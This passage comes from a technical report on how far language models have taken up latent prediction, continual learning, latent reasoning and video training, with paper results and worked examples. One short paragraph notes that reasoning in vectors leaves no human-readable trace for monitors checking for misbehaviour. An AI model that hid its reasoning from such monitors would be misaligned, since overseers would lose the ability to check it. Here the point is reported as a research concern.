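*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that. It trains a second network that takes a user's interactions and produces a personal low-rank adapter for the language model, so each user gets different weights. When new interactions arrive, this network updates a compact summary of the user and produces a new adapter without reprocessing the full history, so the computation per update does not grow over time. But WASP is a research system, its second network does not keep learning after it is trained, and the adapters capture a user's preferences,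 which is a smaller goal than learning a new skill.

Developers have reasons besides algorithmic limits to keep weights fixed. Goodhart says businesses trust a model because it should work today if it worked yesterday, while a model that keeps learning could behave differently for each user. It could also lose an ability or safety behaviour that its developer had tested before release. *RADE* adds that people can sometimes extract memorised text from a model's weights, so anything private that a shared model learned from one customer might reach another. Personal adapters would reduce this risk, but the developer would then have millions of slightly different models to test.

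Some people at the laboratories expected faster progress. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that continual learning may be less difficult than it seems, and reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. So far in 2026, Anthropic has released "dreaming" for agents, which improves an agent's notes but doesn't change its weights.

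## Has prediction in latent space joined next-token prediction?

LeCun's demand for prediction in latent space concerns what a model is trained to predict, whereas memory modules and self-editing change when it learns and where it stores the result. Since 2025, researchers including LeCun have added a latent-prediction term to the training of small language models, and it often helps. These models are also trained on ordinary next-token prediction, and there is no public evidence that any deployed language model has been trained with such a term.

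### Predicting a representation instead of the data

LeCun objects to predicting raw data because, as *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) summarises his argument, the model has to use capacity on low-level details that do not matter. To predict the next frame of a video exactly, a network would have to get the position of every leaf on a tree right. The objection is weaker for text because, as LeCun accepts, a list of probabilities for the next token expresses the uncertainty well. But text has incidental details too. Whether a writer chose "begin" or "start" rarely affects the meaning, yet next-token prediction penalises a model that gave the other word a higher probability.

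LeCun's JEPA design compares representations instead. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, describe the standard version, which works as follows:

1. The training program hides part of an input, such as a few patches of a photograph. A network called the context encoder turns the visible part into a representation.
2. A second network, the target encoder, processes the whole input and produces a vector z for each hidden part.
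3. A predictor receives the context representation and the position of a hidden part, and outputs its own vector ẑ.
4. The loss is the squared distance between the two vectors, L = ‖ẑ − z‖². If ẑ is (1, 3) and z is (2, 1), the loss is 1² + 2² = 5.
5. Gradient training adjusts the context encoder and the predictor. The target encoder's weights follow those of the context encoder slowly, moving 0.4% of the way at each step in Dinh and Vo's experiments.

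If the target encoder leaves out the exact position of each leaf, the predictor does not have to guess it.

The same freedom creates a problem called collapse. Suppose both encoders and the predictor output (1, 1) for every photograph. The distance is then always zero, so the network gets a perfect score without learning anything. Next-token prediction doesn't have this problem, because a person wrote the correct token and training cannot change it.

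Updating the target encoder slowly makes training more stable, but an encoder that gives every input the same vector would still have zero loss. Some methods therefore add a second term to the loss. Contrastive methods penalise a network for giving different inputs similar representations. VICReg, which LeCun helped to design, penalises any number in the representation that varies too little across inputs. SIGReg, a more recent method from Randall Balestriero and LeCun, pushes the representations as a whole towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction.

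Next-token prediction can itself be written as a match between vectors plus protection against collapse, according to *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026). Let h be the model's vector for the text so far, w_y the vector of the correct next token, and w_v the vector of any token v in the vocabulary. The usual loss is then

−ln p = −h·w_y + ln Σ_v exp(h·w_v)

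The first term falls as h lines up with the correct token's vector, and the second rises if h lines up with every token's vector at once. If all the token vectors were identical, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 100,000, or about 11.5, whereas the collapsed JEPA had a loss of zero.

This makes the gap between the two kinds of training look smaller than the public argument suggests. An important difference is that a language model still has to tell every token in a fixed vocabulary apart, while a JEPA can learn which differences to ignore. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* adds a heuristic argument that next-token prediction probably uses some of the model's capacity to represent an author's wording and style, because a passage and its continuation share them.

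### Adding a latent loss to a language model

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, kept the ordinary language loss and added a JEPA term to it:

L = L_tokens + λ · d(Pred(Enc(text)), Enc(code))

Here "text" and "code" are two views of the same content, such as an English description of a search pattern and the same pattern written as a regular expression, a compact notation for matching strings. The language model is the encoder, and its last internal vector for each view represents that view. The model also acts as the predictor, using its own layers to process up to four special tokens that the researchers append to the description. The distance d is based on the angle between the two vectors, and λ sets the term's weight.

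When the researchers fine-tuned a model on next-token prediction alone and recorded the JEPA term without training on it, the term stayed roughly constant. Adding the term to the loss left the model's next-token predictions about as good as before but raised its accuracy on complete answers.

| Model | Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the JEPA term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Regular expressions | 57.3% | 71.5% |
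| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Regular expressions | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| OpenELM, 1.1 billion | Regular expressions | 12.1% | 25.4% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | Regular expressions | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | School mathematics | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Database queries | 47.5% | 50.6% |

The gains are large where ordinary fine-tuning did badly and small where it did well. The researchers tried up to 20 settings of the JEPA term for each case and reported the best, which could account for some of the smallest gains but is unlikely to explain a gain of 14 points. Two small reasoning models improved by about one point or less on school mathematics. None of the models had more than eight billion parameters, so these results provide little evidence about a frontier model that already performs well.

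The method roughly doubles the compute needed for training, because the model processes the two views separately. Huang and colleagues reduced this by leaving the term out of a random share of the training batches. Leaving it out of three-quarters of them cuts the compute to 1.25 times that of ordinary fine-tuning. At the largest amount of compute they tried, this also raised accuracy from 64.0% to 73.1%.

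A harder limitation is the need for paired data. Most pretraining text does not come with a second version that says the same thing in another form. Small models pretrained from scratch on regular expressions and on groups of paraphrases showed modest gains, but these datasets are tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in a normal pretraining run.

Three follow-ups in 2026 addressed these problems. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) removed the need for pairs by assuming that a model's internal vectors should move in a nearly straight line as it reads a sentence. The method picks three positions in the text and adds a loss that compares the direction from the first vector to the second with the direction from the second to the third. For the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the directions are the same and the extra loss is 0. If the third vector is (2, 0),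 the path turns at a right angle and the loss is 1. The model computes these vectors anyway, so the method adds negligible computation.

With this term, a model fine-tuned on one-sixteenth of the regular-expression data matched one given ordinary fine-tuning on all of it. The paper claims that this violates the data term of the scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's error to its size and training data. That claim is too broad, because the best-known scaling laws describe pretraining on general text, and this result comes from fine-tuning on one narrow task. The method is further from LeCun's original idea, since it has no learned predictor.

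*DLLM-JEPA* (Nam, 2026) applied the JEPA loss term to diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Masking makes it easy to create two views of a text, one with 20% of its tokens masked and the other with 70%. The model learns to predict the representation of the heavily masked copy from that of the lightly masked one, while still learning to fill in the missing tokens. A training step takes a third more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, while one for LLM-JEPA takes twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

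Nam reports an improvement on all four tasks with both models tested. The largest, 18.7 points on school mathematics, came from a comparison with a run in which ordinary fine-tuning did unusually badly. When Nam averaged the mathematics results over three runs with a gentler training schedule, the gain was 1.8 points.

Pu, Fan and Lian (2026), in *ER-JEPA*, observed that a model trained with LLM-JEPA can match its target representations almost perfectly and still write the wrong answer. It also sometimes fails on problems it used to get right, so they replayed stored examples in each training step. With the same computing budget, a one-billion-parameter Llama model reached 83.7% on the regular expressions, against 68.8% for LLM-JEPA.

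Most of that gain may come from the extra loss rather than from revisiting old examples. In a control experiment, Pu and colleagues applied the extra loss to the examples the model was already training on, and accuracy reached about 81%. Revisiting old examples added only two to four points. *ER-JEPA* also shows that aligned representations are not enough for a correct answer, which bears on whether a latent loss could replace the language loss.

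### What happens without the language loss

Dinh and Vo tested such a replacement in July 2026. They asked why JEPA training works for images, video and audio but has not become a standard way to train text encoders, the networks that turn text into representations. They argue that a gap in a sentence often has several good completions that differ in meaning, whereas the surroundings of a missing image patch usually narrow down what it can contain.

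Suppose "tea" and "coffee" are equally likely to fill the blank in "She poured the ___ into a cup", and their representations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The prediction with the lowest average squared error is then the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), which represents neither drink. The loss is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 whichever word is correct, and a better predictor can't reduce it. The encoder can reduce the loss by moving the two words to the same point, but then the representation no longer distinguishes tea from coffee. A next-token predictor can instead give each word a probability of one half.

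In general, the expected loss is the sum of two parts:

E‖ẑ − z‖² = E‖ẑ − z̄‖² + E‖z − z̄‖²

Here z̄ is the average of the possible targets in a given context. A better predictor lowers the first part. The second part is the spread of the targets, which only a change in the representation can lower. Dinh and Vo argue that this pushes a text encoder toward collapse.

To test the argument, they trained an image model and a text model with the same kind of JEPA loss alone. The image model was trained on 100,000 photographs. The text model, T-JEPA, used the design of BERT-Large, an older text encoder from Google, and was trained on 100,000 sentences from the web. In each sentence, they hid one to five stretches of up to five tokens each. A separate language model generated 16 alternative completions for each gap, so they could measure how far apart the completions' representations were.

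The image model trained stably. In the text model, the representation of the visible words never gave much information about the hidden ones. At step 9,340, the plausible completions were about twice as spread out as the corresponding image targets, and the loss on new sentences suddenly rose. The representations then collapsed and varied in little more than one direction, with almost every sentence producing a vector that pointed the same way. The spread of the completions also fell sharply because the encoder no longer distinguished between them.

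Dinh and Vo then compared text encoders after training each on three million sentences. They froze the encoders and tested whether their representations were useful for other tasks.

| Training method | Film reviews, positive or negative | Relation between two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, which predicts the masked tokens | 81.9% | 59.7% |
| Barlow Twins, with masked words | 64.3% | 45.6% |
| BYOL, with replaced words | 61.8% | 44.0% |
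| BYOL, with masked words | 50.2% | 34.3% |
| T-JEPA | 50.0% | 33.3% |

Guessing would give about 50% on the first task and 33% on the second, so T-JEPA had learned nothing useful for either. BYOL, which also learns by predicting one representation from another without an explicit term against collapse, failed when words were missing. It did much better when the program swapped some words for others, which left two complete and similar sentences. This suggests that the ambiguity of the gaps causes much of the failure, and that latent prediction can work better on text when both views are complete.

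It is not certain that the lack of predictable targets came before the collapse. Dinh and Vo argue that it did and that it caused the collapse, and their main run fits that account. But when they repeated the training on five other samples of sentences, the representations were already close to collapse for the first five passes through the data, then spread out briefly before collapsing. An encoder that hardly distinguishes between sentences cannot predict much either, so in these runs it is hard to tell which problem caused the other.

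Dinh and Vo also argue that the text systems that benefit from a JEPA term succeed because they keep a generative loss, which trains the model to produce the actual tokens. *LLM-JEPA* reports that accuracy on the regular expressions fell as the language loss was given less weight while the JEPA term kept its full weight. Accuracy was 70.4% with both at full weight, 45.8% with the language loss at a tenth, 1.4% at a hundredth, and 0% with no language loss. Nam never removed the token loss from DLLM-JEPA.

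The 0% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model produced only empty outputs, which is unsurprising when nothing in its training rewarded it for writing an answer. A fairer test would train the representations with the JEPA loss alone and then train a separate decoder to turn them into text. Dinh and Vo came closer to this test by judging T-JEPA's representations directly, and T-JEPA failed.

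Their result is good evidence that developers cannot take the usual JEPA recipe for images, apply it to masked words and drop token prediction. It does not rule out every form of latent prediction for language:

- T-JEPA predicts a single point, without the latent variables that allow for several outcomes in LeCun's own design, so it tests a simpler system than the one he proposed.
- Dinh and Vo did not add SIGReg. They expect that it would prevent collapse but leave the text model unable to predict its targets, and they leave the experiment to future work.
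- Representations of whole sentences might be easier to predict than those of short gaps. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, list Meta's Large Concept Models, from 2024, among systems that generate continuous vectors, and these work in a space of sentence representations.
- The text model was small and had little data, and its training settings were close to those of the image model.

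An earlier system, data2vec (2022), also seems to fit the argument poorly. It learned by predicting the representations of masked content, and *Predict and Reconstruct* credits it with showing that this works for several kinds of data. Dinh and Vo acknowledge that data2vec was tested on language, but they left it out of their comparison. Until someone explains why data2vec worked and T-JEPA did not, T-JEPA's failure may be partly due to the details of training as well as to the nature of language.

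### Predicting the next state or several tokens

Another approach avoids much of the ambiguity by telling the predictor which token came next. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a small network to a transformer. It takes the model's current internal vector h[t] and the next token x[t+1], and predicts the next internal vector:

ĥ[t+1] = h[t] + δ(h[t], x[t+1])

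If the next word is "coffee", the small network only has to predict how the model's internal state changes after reading "coffee". This has nearly the same form as LeCun's world model, with a token in place of an action. Training keeps the ordinary next-token loss. It also treats the true next state as fixed, so the model cannot reduce the small network's prediction error by changing the target.

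*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) uses the same method and explains that its purpose is to make each internal vector hold everything from the earlier text that is useful for predicting the rest. The developer discards the small predictor network after training, so the finished model runs exactly like an ordinary one. It does not use the predictor to compare possible actions, which LeCun's planner would do.

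Deployed models do use a related method called multi-token prediction, which people sometimes mistake for latent prediction. The main network produces one internal vector h[t], and several output heads use it to predict the next k tokens. Wyatt and colleagues give the basic formula, in which the heads work independently:

P(x[t+1], …, x[t+k]) = P(x[t+1] | h[t]) × … × P(x[t+k] | h[t])

Heads that predict tokens independently can produce odd combinations. If a sentence is equally likely to continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", the first head gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each, and the second does the same for "York" and "Angeles". Together they give "New Angeles" a probability of one quarter. Developers still predict several tokens together because this can speed up text generation and encourages the model to account for later tokens.

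Wyatt and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, the open-weight model from which DeepSeek made R1, among the models that use multi-token prediction. This puts the technique at the middle level of absorption. But it does not meet LeCun's requirement that the training error compare representations, because every head still assigns probabilities to tokens and the loss compares those probabilities with the training text. Multi-token prediction may improve the internal representations indirectly, because one vector has to contain information about several future words.

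Ordinary training already leads language models to form some representations of upcoming text, although they aren't trained to predict those representations. Wyatt and colleagues cite a study of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, in which a simple probe could predict two or three tokens ahead from a single internal vector.

LLM-JEPA, its descendants and next-latent prediction are at the shallowest level of absorption. Researchers have demonstrated them in small models, mostly by fine-tuning on narrow tasks. The results give developers reason to try a latent term alongside token prediction, but there is no public test at frontier scale.

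### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model can also reason in latent space. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model turns its internal vector into probabilities, picks one token and reads that token back as its next input. This discards much of the information in the vector, which may contain thousands of numbers, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits.

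Meta's Coconut, introduced in December 2024, reasons without converting each step into a token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes how it works. After reading the question, the model feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input for a set number of steps, then writes its answer in words. To train it, the researchers began with written reasoning and replaced more of it with vectors at each stage.

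One attraction of vectors is that they can represent several ideas at once. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, reports that Coconut's vectors could represent several lines of reasoning, which resembled a search that explores many branches in parallel. *LEPO* (2026) describes a simpler version that mixes the vectors of ordinary tokens. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4, its next input is 0.6 times the vector for "left" plus 0.4 times the vector for "right". In a written chain of thought, the next input would be the vector for only one of those words.

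Later work has made latent reasoning more accurate. CODI, from 2025, trains a model to compress its own written reasoning into vectors. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, let the number of latent steps vary and introduce randomness, so the model can take different routes to an answer. Training makes a route more likely if it leads to a good answer with little computation, but keeps several good routes in use. They report 9.5% higher accuracy and 27.2% shorter reasoning, on average, than strong latent methods. Their method also beat written chains of thought in their tests.

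These experiments are much smaller in scale than the reasoning that made o1 and R1 successful. According to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), existing methods typically use about ten latent steps, whereas R1-Zero's written reasoning could run to tens of thousands of tokens. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes tests on models of up to eight billion parameters as large-scale. Nobody has publicly shown that latent reasoning keeps improving over thousands of steps, as written reasoning does.

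Training is also harder because the model has to compute each latent vector before it can start on the next, whereas the words of a written reasoning example are already known and can be processed in parallel. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) adds that the vectors tend to be unstable, because the model cannot draw on what it learned about language when it produces them. The paper proposes converting the vectors into new non-word tokens and adding these to the model's vocabulary. The model then predicts its latent reasoning one token at a time, which brings the method back to next-token prediction.

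Latent reasoning fits Silver and Sutton's view that human language is unlikely to be the best medium for a machine's thoughts. It only partly meets LeCun's demand. Coconut reasons in an abstract space, but its training still rewards it for writing the right tokens and does not require its vectors to predict the state of anything. Coconut also does not use those vectors to compare the outcomes of different actions.

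On the public evidence, latent reasoning is also at the shallowest level of absorption. Laboratories say they want to keep reasoning readable so that people and monitoring software can check it for signs of misbehaviour. But *Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out that reasoning in vectors leaves no human-readable trace.

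## What has training on video added?

LeCun wants models to predict in latent space largely so that they can learn from video, which he considers the main route to common sense. Developers have since built language models that take video as input, and researchers have trained models to predict video alongside text. In experiments, adding video did little harm to a model's language ability and helped it predict the next view from a moving camera. Even with video training, models do not yet reliably understand how physical events turn out.

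### The byte comparison

LeCun's case for video starts with a comparison of data volumes. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he told a conference in Paris that the public text on the internet amounts to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and that about the same amount of data reaches a child's visual cortex in the first four years of life. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* adds his estimate that a person would need 400,000 years to read that much text.

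The arithmetic is sound. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and at one byte per second per fibre they carry 2 megabytes a second:

57.6 × 10⁶ seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

10¹⁴ bytes of text is about 17 trillion words, at six bytes a word. Reading this much at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would take about 380,000 years.

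The result of LeCun's sum depends on uncertain inputs. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records another version, which assumes ten bytes per second for each fibre and only 10¹³ bytes of text. In that version, the child had seen 50 times as much data as the largest language models. In the 2026 version, the child's total is ten times smaller and the text total is ten times larger, so the child's total is no longer the larger of the two.

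A more basic objection is that bytes do not measure useful information. By LeCun's count, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as many bytes as a billion words of text, and learns almost nothing from it. Some estimates put the flow of information through the optic nerves at 1 to 10 megabits a second, which would reduce the four-year total to between 7 × 10¹² and 7 × 10¹³ bytes. Text can be compressed too, so a fair comparison would use compressed sizes for both.

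LeCun accepts that video is redundant but considers this an advantage. Le records LeCun's argument that self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting one part of its data from another, needs redundancy. Random noise has none, and a model can learn nothing from it. This is a good argument for training on video, but it weakens the argument from byte counts, because they do not measure how much learnable structure the data contain, which is what matters.

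A commenter on the LessWrong post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that such comparisons should include blind and deafblind people, as well as the images that today's models train on. People blind from birth receive almost none of LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes, yet they know that a dropped cup falls. They can learn this by touching and moving things, which is closer to Sutton's account of how infants learn. Video may therefore be a plentiful but unnecessary source of common sense.

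### Three ways to combine video and text

The simplest way to add video is to attach a separate vision encoder to a trained language model. The encoder divides each frame into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small adapter network converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for its tokens, and further training teaches the model to answer questions about the video. If the training loss covers only the answers, the model learns to describe video but never has to predict the next frame.

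A developer can instead mix video into pretraining from the start. Early systems converted images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so that next-token prediction could handle them like words. A newer method, Transfusion, keeps images as continuous vectors and trains one network with separate losses for text and images.

The third method pairs the language model with a video generator. The generator bases its output on the language model's internal vectors. Some developers use an adapter to connect two already trained networks, while others train the two together.

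All three have to limit the number of frames. An encoder that produces 256 vectors per frame turns a minute of video into 15,360 vectors at one frame a second, and into 368,640 at 24 frames a second. The lower rate takes much less computation, but a glass falling from a 75-centimetre table hits the floor in 0.39 seconds, so the whole fall can happen between two frames.

A product that accepts video may not have been pretrained on any, because developers can add an encoder to a finished language model. But some deployed models were pretrained on video. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 lists video among the pretraining data, and Meta said in April 2025 that it had pretrained the open-weight Llama 4 on text, images and video together. Neither company published a comparison with a version trained without video, so outsiders cannot tell how much video contributed. The disclosures also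 do not establish what later models were trained on.

### A controlled test of pretraining on video

The best public evidence on what video training adds comes from much smaller models. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues at Meta and New York University, with LeCun among the senior researchers, trained models from scratch. Most earlier projects had started from a trained language model, which made it hard to separate the effects of visual training from the abilities the model already had.

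Their standard model had 2.3 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion were active for each token. It trained on web text, unlabelled video at one frame a second, captioned images, and video that came with a record of the camera's movements or of the actions shown. The loss combined the two kinds of prediction:

L = L_text + 3 · L_vision

L_text is the usual next-token loss. For L_vision, the training program mixes the vector z that represents a frame with random noise ε to get (1 − t)ε + tz, where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The model has to predict z − ε, the direction from the noise to the clean frame. If one number in z is 4, the noise is 0 and t is 0.25, the model receives 1 and should output 4. To generate a frame, the model starts from pure noise and follows its predicted directions in 25 small steps.

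The vectors come from SigLIP 2, an existing image encoder whose weights stay frozen. The visual loss therefore compares representations instead of pixels, as LeCun advocates, and the representations cannot collapse because the encoder is frozen. He might still object to the choice of encoder, since SigLIP 2 learned its representations with the help of language.

Tong and colleagues measured language ability by perplexity. A perplexity of 13 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. They compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models trained on the same text plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding unlabelled video slightly improved perplexity on web text the model had not seen, but slightly worsened it on a collection of notes that was less like the training text. Adding captioned images worsened perplexity more, which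 Tong and colleagues attribute to the unusual style of captions.

This result shows that a model can learn from a large amount of video without losing much of its language ability. It does not show that video is as good a use of computing power as more text, because the models with video had twice as much training in total. In a separate scaling comparison at 10²¹ operations, the combined model did slightly better than a text-only model, with a perplexity of 13.3 on web text against 13.6. With a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only a few of many small subnetworks, the text-only model did slightly better, at 12.0 against 12.3. Differences this small are weak evidence that video either helps or harms language.

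Video helped more with questions about pictures. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion of video did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of questions alone. But models trained with plain text or captioned images in place of the video also beat the questions-only model, so some of the benefit probably came from more varied data.

### Predicting the result of an action

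Tong and colleagues also tested whether the model could act as a world model for a robot finding its way around. Given four camera frames and a movement written as text, it predicted the next view. They then used it for planning:

1. A planner proposes 120 sequences of eight movements, each covering two seconds.
2. The model predicts the frames that each sequence would produce.
3. The planner compares the last predicted frame of each sequence with a picture of the goal.
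4. It averages the movements of the five best sequences to get its plan.

This is the combination of predictor and planner that LeCun wants. The test compared the plans with routes that robots had taken, so no robot had to carry out the plans.

A model trained on 50 billion tokens of robot navigation and 50 billion of ordinary video planned more accurately than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation alone. Captioned images and text also helped, but pure video helped most. This is the clearest sign in the study that training on video teaches a model something about what follows an action.

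In another test, Tong and colleagues kept the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data. They found that 1% was enough for competitive performance and concluded that the model gets most of its ability from general training. That conclusion may be too strong, because part of the data that replaced the navigation recordings was video with written descriptions of actions, which gave the model other practice at connecting actions with results. Navigation is also a fairly easy test of physical understanding, since walls and trees mostly don't move.

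Extending these results to frontier models could be expensive. Tong and colleagues estimated how much data models of different sizes need to make the best use of a given computing budget, and found that the need grows faster for images than for text. The ratio of visual data to text would need to be 14 times as high for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with one billion, and 51 times as high for a model with a trillion. A mixture-of-experts design narrows the difference between images and text. These projections come from small models, but they suggest that developers cannot keep the same mixture of text and video as their models grow.

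### Veo 3 as a reasoner

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Google DeepMind researchers Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for broader abilities in Veo 3, a video generator that Google released in 2025. They gave it a starting picture and a written instruction, and it generated eight seconds of video. For a maze, the instruction was to slide a red circle along the white path to a green one. The researchers compared this frame-by-frame process to a language model's chain of thought and called it "chain-of-frames".

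A study of Google's Veo 3 analysed 18,384 videos covering 62 informal tasks and seven measured ones, none of which Google had specifically trained the model to do. Veo 3 could outline objects, remove backgrounds and complete symmetrical patterns. It solved 78% of five-by-five mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, announced about half a year earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes presented as text but worse on nine-by-nine ones.

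The maze score is a pass@10, which counts a maze as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so it does not show that Veo 3 is reliable. If all the mazes were equally hard, a success rate of one in seven per attempt would give a score of about 78%. Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 4% to 68% for single attempts on random symmetrical patterns. On visual analogies that involved rotating or reflecting an object, Veo 3 scored below the one-third expected from guessing.

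It is also unclear how much of the reasoning came from video. A language model rewrites the user's prompt before Veo 3 generates anything, and Wiedemer and colleagues say this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry patterns or a robot-navigation task from the picture. The language model therefore probably doesn't explain those three results, but the check did not cover all 62 tasks.

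Later papers found similar strengths but were more cautious about calling the result reasoning. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of problem and found it promising on short, local movements but weak on long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. The paper concluded that such models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. *V-ReasonBench* (2025), which scored the last frame of videos from six models, also found a gap between the models' picture quality and their reasoning.

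Scoring only the last frame can make a model look better than it is, because a circle that passes through a wall may still end up on the green spot. When *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) checked the whole video, accuracy fell from 66% to below 30% for Veo 3.1 and from 70% to below 30% for OpenAI's Sora 2. The lower figures are the relevant ones for LeCun's purposes, since a planner could not use a route that goes through walls.

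Training may improve these scores, since Veo 3 was not trained specifically for the tasks. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) notes that researchers had produced many tests but few large training sets, which made it hard to study whether video reasoning improves with scale.

### Do the generated events obey physics?

Veo 3's failures included a dropped glass that did not break and stood itself upright after landing. Such mistakes remained common in 2026. *Physion-Eval* (2026) had experts examine clips from five leading video generators, each based on a real video of a clear physical process. They found at least one physical error in 83.3% of clips showing the action from outside and 93.5% of those showing it from the point of view of the person acting. This standard is strict, because one small error is enough to fail a clip.

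Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, replaced most of the human judgement with measurements. When the video shows a falling ball, for example, software tracks the ball's position and checks whether the distance fallen grows with the square of the time. The researchers tested eight models on 40 such tasks. Physics counts for 85% of the overall score and visual consistency for 15%, but a video that fails the consistency check gets no credit for physics.

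The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100. All eight models scored above 93 on water settling to the same level in connected vessels. They averaged only 26.61 on free fall, where the balls moved smoothly but did not accelerate correctly. Every video passed the consistency check, which contributed 12 to 15 points, so the average physics score must have been between about 14 and 17 out of 100.

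None of the models earned any credit for physics when a block of ice with a stone inside melted in water. The water level should fall, because the stone displaces its own weight in water while the ice keeps it afloat, but only its own volume once it sinks. Learning what melting ice usually looks like gives a model little basis for predicting this.

The measuring software also makes errors. It gave simple animations that obeyed the laws of physics an average score of 97.5, but its rankings of generated videos matched a human's for only 52% of pairs, compared with 57% agreement between two humans. The test is therefore better at revealing large failures, such as those in free fall, than at ranking models with similar scores.

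### Telling what will happen and showing it

A model can pass many physics tests by generating the most familiar outcome. *SciWorldBench* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes this harder with 222 pairs of experiments that differ in one condition and should end differently. For example, an unpeeled orange floats because its peel contains air, while a peeled one sinks. Seedance 2.5 generated a floating orange in both cases. A model that ignored the condition could get half of the videos right but no complete pair.

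The study tested ten models and had another AI model judge the videos without access to the condition or the correct answer. It repeated the test on six of the ten with the correct outcome written into the prompt.

| Model | Single videos correct | Both videos in a pair correct | Both correct when the prompt stated the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 53.8% | 24.8% | Not tested |
| MiniMax-H3 | 39.9% | 7.2% | 33.3% |
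| Cosmos3-Super | 37.8% | 9.0% | 27.5% |
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B | 16.2% | 1.4% | 3.6% |

Cosmos3-Super, an open-weight model from Nvidia, can answer in text as well as generate video, so Yang and colleagues could compare the two abilities in one system. It predicted both outcomes correctly in text for 63.1% of the pairs, but generated both correctly in video for only 9.0%. Stating the outcome in the prompt raised the video figure to 27.5%, so some of the failures came from not applying predictions the model could make in text. Most of the gap remained, which means the model often could not show the right event even when the prompt described it.

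This result complicates LeCun's claim that common sense comes mainly from watching. The model did much better in words, and it may have learned those answers from text, since the floating orange is a popular classroom experiment. But the comparison does not show where the knowledge came from, and answering in words is easier than drawing every frame. Still, a system can describe a scene accurately and state what will happen next without being able to simulate it.

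A planner needs a simulation, or at least a prediction that changes correctly when the action changes. Tong and colleagues showed that training on video can help a small model make such predictions for two seconds of navigation. In SciWorldBench, when both videos in a pair showed a clear outcome, even the best model repeated the outcome 55.7% of the time. By LeCun's specification, these video generators are not yet dependable world models.

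Their failures do not refute his case for video, because he expects models that generate every pixel to invent plausible details. The Next Web reports his claim that his company's own video models, which predict in an abstract space, can already detect when something impossible happens on screen. Detecting an impossible event is useful, but it is easier than predicting which of two possible events will follow.

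## How much do the critics' own systems borrow from language models?

Some of the critics' systems contain parts of a trained language model, while others share only more general methods with today's models. VL-JEPA, from LeCun's line of research, and PAN 2, from Eric Xing's group in Abu Dhabi, reuse language-model parts. V-JEPA 2, the main video model in LeCun's line, does not, except in a version that answers questions. World Labs started Atlas from scratch but used much of a language model's design. David Silver's company Ineffable Intelligence and Sutton's Oak Lab have not yet shown a complete system publicly, so outsiders cannot judge what their systems borrow.

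A system borrows more from a language model by reusing its trained weights than by sharing its design, because the weights hold what the model learned from text. If a planner starts from a language model and works well, its success is partly due to next-token prediction. A shared design implies much less, because although all the systems below rely mainly on transformers, researchers now use transformers for images and sound as routinely as for text.

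| System | Main training data | What training teaches it to predict | Parts from a trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Unlabelled video | Representations of hidden parts of a video | None |
| V-JEPA 2 for video questions | The same video, then questions and answers | The words of the answer | A complete language model |
| VL-JEPA | Images and video with text | The representation of a text | Part of its predictor, and its text encoder |
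| LeWorldModel, a small planner | Recordings of simulated tasks | The representation of the next state | None |
| Atlas | Text, images, video and 3D | New views of a scene | None, by World Labs' account |
| PAN 2 | Video, plus the text behind its language model | Changes in an internal state, then the video | The part that plans events |

### V-JEPA 2 and planning with a robot arm

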